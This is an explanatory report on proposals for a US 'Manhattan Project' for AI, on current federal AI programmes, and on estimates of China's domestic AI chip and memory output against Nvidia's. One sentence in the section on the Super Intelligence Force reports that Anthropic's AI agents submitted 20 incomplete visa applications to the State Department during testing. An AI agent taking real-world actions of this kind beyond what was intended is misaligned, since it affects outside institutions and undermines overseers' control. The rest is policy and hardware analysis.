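# China's Domestic AI Chips and the Case For and Against a Manhattan Project for AI

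## What is the race, and what kind of national project is proposed?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national security. American companies are ahead, partly because they can buy better chips than their Chinese rivals. Since 2024, several American analysts and officials have argued that the government cannot leave this competition to private companies. They want a federal effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. People have used that name for plans ranging from university research grants to a guarded site where the country's best AI researchers would work. Whether such a project would be wise depends on what kind its supporters have in mind, how soon China can make comparable chips, and what those chips would do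 for China.

### Chips, compute and the lead

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of what a modern AI model needs. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia first shipped in 2022. It performs up to about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. For a training run, it equals the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the running time, times the share of the theoretical speed achieved in practice. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed deliver roughly 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A developer with half as many chips has to wait twice as long, train a smaller model or find a more efficient method. Developers also need chips after training, to serve users and run the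 experiments that lead to better methods.

A frontier laboratory develops AI models that are among the best in the world at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are American-owned examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company close behind them.

Two terms describe what such laboratories may eventually produce. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance if cheap, competent systems took over most office work. The Trump administration, however, has begun to call AI in general "super intelligence", or "SI", and President Trump has told the executive branch to use the term in its documents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop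 on the Beat'* (2026). A federal document about "SI" is therefore often about today's AI systems.

The case for a national project usually starts from the premise that more compute makes AI more capable. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the densest patterns, and most of the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor comes from South Korea. Export controls, which require firms to get a government licence before supplying certain goods to certain buyers, restrict what reaches China. If China learns to make comparable chips in quantity, the controls lose their force and the American lead, meaning the time China would need to reach present American capability, may shrink. Supporters of a national project argue that a shrinking lead in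 such an important technology is too serious for companies to handle alone, so the state should take charge.

Much of this fairly describes the present. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, found in November 2026 that Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia in advanced chips. It also found that a large gap in computing power remains, chiefly because of export controls, as UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) relays from the broadcaster CNBC.

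Compute is a less reliable source of advantage than it looks, though. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper also from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China could gain a real advantage in AI for the physical economy even if controls on training compute worked perfectly. Open models, which anyone may download and run, reduce the compute that a factory needs to put AI to use. China has an enormous manufacturing base, and each deployment there yields industrial data that nobody else has.

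The final step, from a shrinking lead to state control, follows least directly from the rest of the argument. It holds only if a lead is worth having, a government would keep it better than companies would, and China would not respond by speeding up. Someone who accepts all the claims about chips could just as well conclude that Washington should tighten export controls or negotiate.

The kind of national project also depends heavily on what the race is for. Some people mean a race to build a sufficiently powerful AI system first, which would give the winner something close to a decisive advantage. The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race won by "whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem", and its reasons for racing include global standards and economic reward. In this second race, countries compete for customers, and one of the three orders on the site,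 from July 2025, promotes the export of American chips, models and standards to allies. A government has strong reason to keep its AI secret if it expects AI to work as a decisive weapon, but little reason to if it wants the world to adopt it. Official statements tend to conflate these two ideas of the race.

### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most influential version of the argument in June 2024, in a series of essays titled *Situational Awareness*. The compute used to train leading models had been roughly tripling each year, and better algorithms had been adding a similar gain. If both trends continued, he thought it plausible that AI systems could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Laboratories could then run a vast number of copies of such a system to do AI research, and might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.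 He argued that this would lead to superintelligence, and that even a modest lead in developing it could give a decisive military advantage.

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. Aschenbrenner judged that the laboratories protected their weights and research secrets about as well as ordinary start-ups do, which was far too weakly to stop a determined Chinese intelligence service. He argued that only a government could provide adequate protection and a proper chain of command. A secure lead would also give the Americans some room to slow down at the most dangerous moments and work on safety.

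He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mostly as a forecast, but he plainly also favoured it as the least bad way of handling superintelligence. Formally, the project would be looser than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggests. He did not think the state had to nationalise the laboratories. They might instead form a joint venture with the large cloud companies and the government, or have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of military aircraft makers. In practice, however, the core researchers would move to a secure location and the national security agencies would be in charge. He also expected single computing clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2028 and more than a trillion by the end of the decade.

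If AI systems that do AI research bring only steady improvement, a few months' lead is worth much less, and the case for emergency powers weakens. The argument about command does not depend on how fast AI accelerates research. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticizes how nuclear analogies steer AI policy, but she accepts that the heads of a few frontier companies make decisions whose later effects could harm millions of people. This supports some public check on them, but it does not settle whether that check should be a regulator or a national project.

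In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program". According to MeriTalk, this was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's annual report. The Commission's *Recommendations* gives the program's purpose as "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Its definition of AGI is odd, because it starts with systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then requires that they outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. The first part describes something like a competent human generalist, while the second is close to superintelligence. A programme to build one would differ in cost and danger from a programme to build the other.

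The Commission's practical requests were more conventional than the headline. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad, multi-year authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority for US defence orders. Suppliers must generally fill DX-rated orders before those of other customers. The Commission therefore proposed to buy the work from private firms and use compulsion where materials ran short, but it did not ask for a state laboratory or government ownership of the models.

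Two years later the idea has dropped out of view. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens instead with a proposal for a single economic statecraft agency that would combine the enforcement of export controls and sanctions. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI production "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, mentions no Manhattan-style programme. The AI proposals in that summary would require independent security assessments before Chinese open models are put to sensitive uses, and would require exporters to prove that selling advanced chips to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that America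 needs. A news summary can leave things out, and the Commission may never have formally withdrawn its earlier advice, but its emphasis has moved from building AGI to controlling what passes between the two countries.

In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons cites the remark, which Wright made while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, originally a Manhattan Project site. The remark brought no budget or legal powers, but it matters because of the department Wright leads. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, and it went on to run the largest federal AI programme that has borrowed the comparison.

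### What exists now

Trump created that programme, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. Officials have likened it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Its purpose is to apply AI to science. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, told FedScoop that people tend to miss that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering" (*Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*). The order directs the energy secretary to build a "cooperative system for research" with companies and universities, centred on a digital platform that gives researchers access to government data, computing power and AI tools.

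On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy named the first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The subjects range from rare-earth extraction to particle accelerators, and the largest award, $60 million over three years, is for nuclear energy. Small teams receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work. In October the department added six smaller projects and 12 larger ones. The larger ones are worth $159 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297 projects.

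The size of the Genesis budget depends on what one counts. The department's main call for research proposals offered $293 million. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports commitments of more than $5 billion from more than 15 agencies, including datasets and research facilities as well as grants. Even that larger figure is only about half of one per cent of the cost of the trillion-dollar cluster in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Genesis may be very good for science, but it was not designed to beat China to superintelligence.

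A separate policy concerns the frontier laboratories. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security roles in the secure release of frontier models. The order allows companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Although sharing is voluntary, Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* describes the order as a clear break with the earlier hands-off approach.

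Trump and a group of AI executives then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting in Washington on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump told it to coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the proper role of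 government. That period began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so the report is due by about 12 February 2027.

Clayton does talk about a race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). But the Force is not a research laboratory. At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk and, Stan reports, discussed no new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs is building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

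That system may become compulsory. MeriTalk reports that Clayton, explaining why the Force is considering mandatory reports, cited an episode in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's work as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and acting as the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

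### Degrees of state control

All of these schemes can be called a national project, so it helps to ask what happens under each one when a company refuses to take part.

Under coordination, little happens to a company that refuses to take part. Agencies share information and agree on policy, and companies cooperate because they want to or because refusal would look bad. Under contracts and subsidy, a company that refuses loses money, which can hurt. Anthropic was among the first industrial partners of the Genesis Mission. After a dispute with the Defense Department early in 2026, the administration ordered a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and FedScoop found that the company was no longer on the list of partners. Anthropic still kept its laboratory, its models and its freedom to decide what to build next.

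Compulsory direction takes away some of that freedom. The law can require a company to fill government orders first, hand over a model for inspection, or stop one line of work and start another. Some of these commands restrict a company far more than others. A duty to report accidents does not change its research agenda, while an order to merge with a competitor and move to a military site replaces that agenda. Public ownership goes further, because the state owns the laboratory, the chips or the resulting models and appoints the people who run them.

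Government ownership counts as the tightest arrangement only if it brings control. In 2025 the federal government bought just under a tenth of the chip maker Intel but took no seat on its board, so the stake gave it less say over Intel's products than a single DX-rated order could. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses similar holdings in AI companies, mainly as a way to spread the wealth that AI may create rather than to win a race.

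| Proposal or programme | Degree of control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project (2024) | Contracts in form, close to compulsory direction in effect | Companies keep their legal identity, but security agencies run the work at a secure site |
| The Commission's recommendation (2024) | Contracts and subsidy, with one compulsory element | Multi-year contracts for private firms, plus DX priority over other customers |
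| Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" (2025) | Unspecified | A comparison without a budget or powers |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | Contracts and subsidy | Grants and shared facilities for research teams that apply |
| Executive order on frontier models (June 2026) | Coordination | Companies choose whether to share models before release |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Coordination | Signatories face no legal penalty |
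| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Coordination | Advice and incident reports, which may become mandatory |
| Government stakes in AI firms (under discussion) | Partial public ownership | Control depends on the size and terms of the holding |

Secrecy is separate from government control. The Energy Department publishes a list of the Genesis projects it funds, while a private laboratory with no public money can keep its methods secret. Aschenbrenner's plan combines tight control with tight secrecy, and its goal is superintelligence. No American programme announced so far has all three features.

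Most steps towards tighter control would need more than a president's signature. Trump set up the Force by announcement, but contracts on the scale the Commission wanted would need money from Congress, as would buying a frontier laboratory. Priority ratings are partly an exception because they rest on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming members who promise to investigate AI companies and Nvidia, and a push from both parties to write stricter limits on chip sales to China into the annual defence bill.

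## How much AI compute can China make for itself?

Stricter limits on chip sales would hurt China less if its own factories could supply the chips it cannot buy, but so far they supply only a small part. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute this year as Nvidia. Much of that output contains foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or had smuggled in. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the figure would be about 0.5 per cent.

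Making AI compute takes several steps, and a country that is weak at one gains little from being strong at the rest. One factory prints the processor, or logic die, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Another makes the memory. A packaging plant joins the two, and engineers then link thousands of finished chips and write the software that runs them.

### The logic die

SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, makes most of the country's advanced logic dies. It has no EUV machines, so it uses an older kind of ultraviolet light and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines than one exposure could. The extra exposures take time and make errors more likely. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects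 TSMC to stay roughly twice as dense through 2030, since it does not expect China's state-backed attempt to build an EUV machine to yield results before then.

Large dies also fail more often than small ones. Suppose that defects fall at random across a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then contains A × D defects on average, and the probability that it contains none is

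Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield. Epoch AI works through an example based on a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². If 70 per cent of these dies work, D must be about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print, would then contain 2.1 defects on average, and only about 12 per cent of such dies would work. The 70 per cent is an assumption rather than a measurement. Real defects also tend to cluster, and designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest, so large dies usually do somewhat better than the formula predicts.

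This would explain why Huawei's latest chip uses smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in the example, the smaller size raises yield from about 18 per cent to 35 per cent, so about twice as much of the silicon on each wafer ends up in working dies. Yield was less of a concern for the 910C because TSMC had made many of its dies for a shell company that passed them on to Huawei, but the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

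The smaller dies make Huawei's chips somewhat slower. AI chips run faster on less precise numbers, and much current AI work uses numbers of only 8 or 4 bits. The Ascend 950 performs about one quadrillion (10^15) operations a second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as an H100.

SMIC can probably make plenty of these dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000. The yield formula makes this believable. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², and about 49 of them would work at a 35 per cent yield. Twenty thousand wafers a month would give Huawei enough dies for nearly six million Ascend 950s a year, about four times the total number of AI chips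 it is likely to make in 2026.

Huawei's AI chips compete for wafers with phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but Huawei is also building its own factories. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, reports that MetaX, a smaller Chinese designer, put a chip into mass production in May 2026 that it says uses an entirely domestic process. But a Chinese economist quoted in the article calls advanced manufacturing a key weakness.

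### Memory

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is the tighter limit. An AI model's weights are too large to fit on the logic die, so the processor has to keep reading them from memory as it works. HBM makes these reads fast because manufacturers stack eight or more memory dies right beside the processor and connect the stack to it with thousands of fine wires.

A stack works only if every layer works, so small failure rates compound. If each of eight layers has a 95 per cent chance of working, about 66 per cent of the stacks will work. If the chance is 85 per cent, only about 27 per cent will.

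CXMT, China's largest memory maker, gets working chips from only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E output, against about 70 per cent at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to a Reuters report relayed by Popa (2026) in *CXMT to start AI memory production*. CXMT nevertheless planned in October to start production within two months. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees this as a sign of China's memory shortage. The South Korean makers have already moved on to the next generation, HBM4. People familiar with CXMT say it is three to five years behind those makers, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

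CXMT has ample money and wafer capacity. It made a net profit of about $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and each of its three factories can process around 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But nearly all of that capacity is used for ordinary memory, and the same article finds that no Chinese company can yet produce HBM in volume. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of its newest chips is made in China.

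Cambricon, another AI chip designer, and Alibaba's chip division are testing CXMT's HBM3E for products that could ship in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, which cites The Information.

Huawei has relied partly on foreign HBM stockpiled before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before then, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei has also found a way to use less HBM by exploiting a difference between two stages of answering a user.

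In the first stage, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its speed at arithmetic matters most. In the second stage, called decoding, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move in and out of memory, matters most. Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR, meant for prefill, has slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones, which CXMT makes in quantity. The 950DT, meant for decoding and training, has HBM and two and a half times the bandwidth.

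### Packaging and linked systems

A packaging plant mounts the logic dies and memory on a thin slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for decades, and Epoch AI counts this as a relative strength. Huawei will need that strength because it plans a nearly fourfold rise in performance from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in 2028. SMIC's next process is likely to fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages also make failures more expensive, because one bad joint can ruin a whole set of good parts.

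Huawei is most competitive in linking finished chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C. If each system has 384 chips, that would be more than 384,000 chips. This is plausible because Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 653,000 910Cs in 2025.

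The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can in principle link 8,192 chips, but that number is not directly comparable with Nvidia's 72. Every chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with every other at full speed. A full SuperPoD has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, so data moving between distant chips shares links with other traffic. Programmers can still get good results if they keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works at full size. The SuperPoD it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

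A good network lets Huawei waste less of each chip's speed and makes it possible to train large models on weak chips, but it does not increase the number of chips. By the 8-bit measure, the 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD together match about 4,100 H100s.

### Software

Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer gets. Leading laboratories have used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years, and their engineers find faults that Nvidia then fixes. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI reports that they still could not complete a training run and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

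DeepSeek has since done much of the missing work itself. In September 2026 it released basic software components for the Ascend 950, and on 1 December it published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on those chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) also covers the December release. The code already handles a large share of live traffic, so other Chinese companies can start from a working system.

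All of this concerns inference, which means running a finished model for users. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and one slow or faulty part can delay the rest. Huawei's training systems based on the 950DT were still in testing in December, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026). *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that, according to several sources, DeepSeek plans to train its next large model on the next generation of Ascend chips. A successful run would be the clearest sign yet that the R2 failure came from early software rather than a lasting weakness.

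### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip production from the supply of memory. It starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the resulting memory in 2026 and about two-thirds by 2028, and that a smaller maker, XMC, adds a tenth as much as CXMT. After allowing for yield and for the five months between a new wafer and a finished chip, it divides the memory by the amount each chip needs. It includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory as separate sources.

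The result is about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The table splits Huawei's total by where the memory was made. The chip numbers come from Epoch AI. The last column is calculated from them by counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigning the remainder to the 910C.

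| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

More than two-fifths of the compute from China's domestic chips depends on foreign memory, and the largest part of that relies on a stockpile that will soon run out. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Adding chips with slower memory brings the total that doesn't depend on foreign memory to about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output.

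These numbers are less precise than they look. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of smuggling is speculative. Two assumptions about timing, including the five-month delay, reduce the 2026 figure for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. But Nvidia's advantage is so large that errors of this size do not change the ranking. Even at the favourable end of the study's uncertainty range, Huawei produces 6 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

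Patel and colleagues were gloomier a year earlier, forecasting that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, but the two are not independent because both rely on SemiAnalysis's work. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei avoided this problem by using the slower memory in a chip for prefill, where memory speed matters less.

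Huawei's customers are short of chips. Companies that switched to the 950DT after new American controls in November face waits until the second half of 2027, 聯合新聞網 reports. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, does not expect world supply to meet demand before 2029, and thinks China may take longer, according to 世界新聞網's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年*. Xu also says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). He may well be right, but American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of that market, so outselling Nvidia there is weak evidence of how much China can produce.

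### The gap in 2028 and 2030

China's supply of HBM should grow quickly. To see how much this would help, Epoch AI treats the gap in compute as the product of two ratios:

gap in compute = (Nvidia's usable HBM ÷ Huawei's) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte ÷ Huawei's)

For Huawei, this calculation includes only chips with Chinese HBM. The same method works for memory bandwidth if the second ratio uses bandwidth per gigabyte.

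| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The memory shortage would ease a great deal in two years, but Nvidia's chips would improve so much that the overall gap in compute would only halve. Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

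The 2028 total covers only Huawei. Including Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers would raise it by only about half, because they would be left with the memory that the study does not assign to Huawei.

Nvidia's ninefold advantage in compute per gigabyte depends heavily on how much memory it puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. Early reports put the figure at one terabyte, in which case the same supply of memory would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's gap would narrow to perhaps 25 times. Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes, which would widen the gap.

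Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is rougher and deliberately generous to China. It assumes that Chinese companies will start two million memory wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. China would then be starting 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make two years earlier.

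### Evidence for a smaller gap

In September 2026, Huawei brought its plans forward and published figures for chips due in 2028 and 2029. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, with twice the speed of the 950DT, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027 on 4-bit numbers. If the 960DT arrives on time, the ratio will be about 9 instead.

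A faster chip adds less to total compute when memory is scarce. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT that Epoch AI assumes Huawei is making in 2026. Each chip would use three times the memory to provide twice the compute. The 960DT may be much better for large models, but Huawei would be able to build fewer of these chips.

The figures for 2029 do not change the conclusion much either. For its 2030 scenario, Epoch AI guessed that the Ascend 980 would perform 16 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Huawei now promises 28 quadrillion, although Tom's Hardware notes that the number is preliminary. Counting the whole increase would raise the scenario to between 21 and 32 million H100-equivalents. But on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI normally uses for its comparisons, Huawei promises 7.2 quadrillion. This is slightly less than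 the original guess implies, since chips usually run about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 4-bit ones.

The new plans weaken the forecast of 1 per cent in 2028 as an estimate of everything China could make without foreign memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's earlier plans that the company would keep using slower memory. But the updated list includes an Ascend 960PR, due in the third quarter of 2027, with only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, so Huawei seems to be planning another chip that needs little or no HBM. In 2026 such chips provide about three times as much compute as those with Chinese HBM, so a forecast that leaves them out could be substantially too low.

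Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and probably costs about half as much, so a buyer may get the same bandwidth for the money. In DeepSeek's live figures from December, each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour at 80 per cent load, against 318.1 yuan for an unnamed competitor, 赵 reports. The competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code lists that family of chips among its requirements. Huawei's chip thus did 37 per cent as much paid work, although its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is 17 per cent of the GB200's, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

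Relative to Nvidia's chips, Ascend chips ran this model about twice as well as they should have on paper. Epoch AI had expected them to do worse than on paper because their software was immature. DeepSeek has tuned its model and code to Huawei's hardware, and the workload suited the chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that about 97 per cent of the input was text that the system had already processed and could look up, so there was little prefill left to do. Users also got slower answers, at about 138 tokens a second instead of 239.

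The usual comparison in H100-equivalents probably understates how useful Huawei's chips are for serving users. If every Ascend chip counted double, Huawei's 2026 output would rise from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's to just under 8 per cent. Nobody has published comparable figures for training, which depends more on arithmetic and so suits the chips less.

### What would have to change before 2030

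In the long term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. This packs more transistors into the same area without a finer process. Huawei has used the method in a phone processor, where it raised density by 54 per cent, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Export controls do not cover most of the machines needed to bond two layers, so China can buy them.

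AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. If a factory bonds two whole wafers before separating the good dies from the bad, a stack works only when both of its dies work. At the defect density in the earlier example, about half of the stacked phone dies would work, but fewer than 2 per cent of stacked 800 mm² dies would. AI chips also draw hundreds of watts, against perhaps ten for a phone processor, so the heat from two layers is harder to remove. Epoch AI reports that Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia will reportedly ship stacked logic with denser layers in 2028.

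A more immediate possibility is that developers will learn to do without HBM. CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory, so the limit would then be the supply of logic dies. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC will make 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027. If SMIC used them all for Ascend 950s, a 35 per cent yield would give Huawei nearly 24 million chips a year, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. That would be an enormous increase, but only about an eighth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. Better yields and Huawei's own factories could raise the total, but even the 12 million figure assumes that SMIC stops making advanced chips for phones and everything else.

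More memory alone will therefore not let China catch up this decade. This conclusion depends most on the assumption that SMIC stays at its present class of process, with no EUV machines and no stacked AI chips, until 2030. For China to catch up, that assumption would have to prove wrong by about 2028, to leave time for mass production, and CXMT would have to expand its HBM output at least as fast as in the optimistic scenario. Each is possible, but both together look unlikely.

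The forecasts also assume that Nvidia can keep expanding. Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a war or blockade there could narrow the gap within months, regardless of SMIC's progress.

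## Do export controls slow China or hasten its self-sufficiency?

SMIC works without EUV machines, and Huawei has been relying on a stockpile of foreign memory, because the United States and its allies refuse to sell China better tools and parts. Washington intended these controls to slow China. Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers captive customers, more money and a reason to hurry.

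### What the rules restrict

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes most American export controls on chips. These controls can also cover chips made abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan needs an American licence if its maker used certain American technology or tools.

Some controls mainly reduce the volume of compute that China can get, while others mainly reduce the performance of each chip.

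| Restricted item | Effect on China's compute |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Fewer foreign chips, and none of the fastest |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fewer complete Chinese chips, and slower memory in some of them |
| Manufacturing tools | Lower transistor density without EUV, and slower expansion of factories |
| Foreign foundry services | Chinese designers have to use SMIC, which has a coarser process and fewer wafers |
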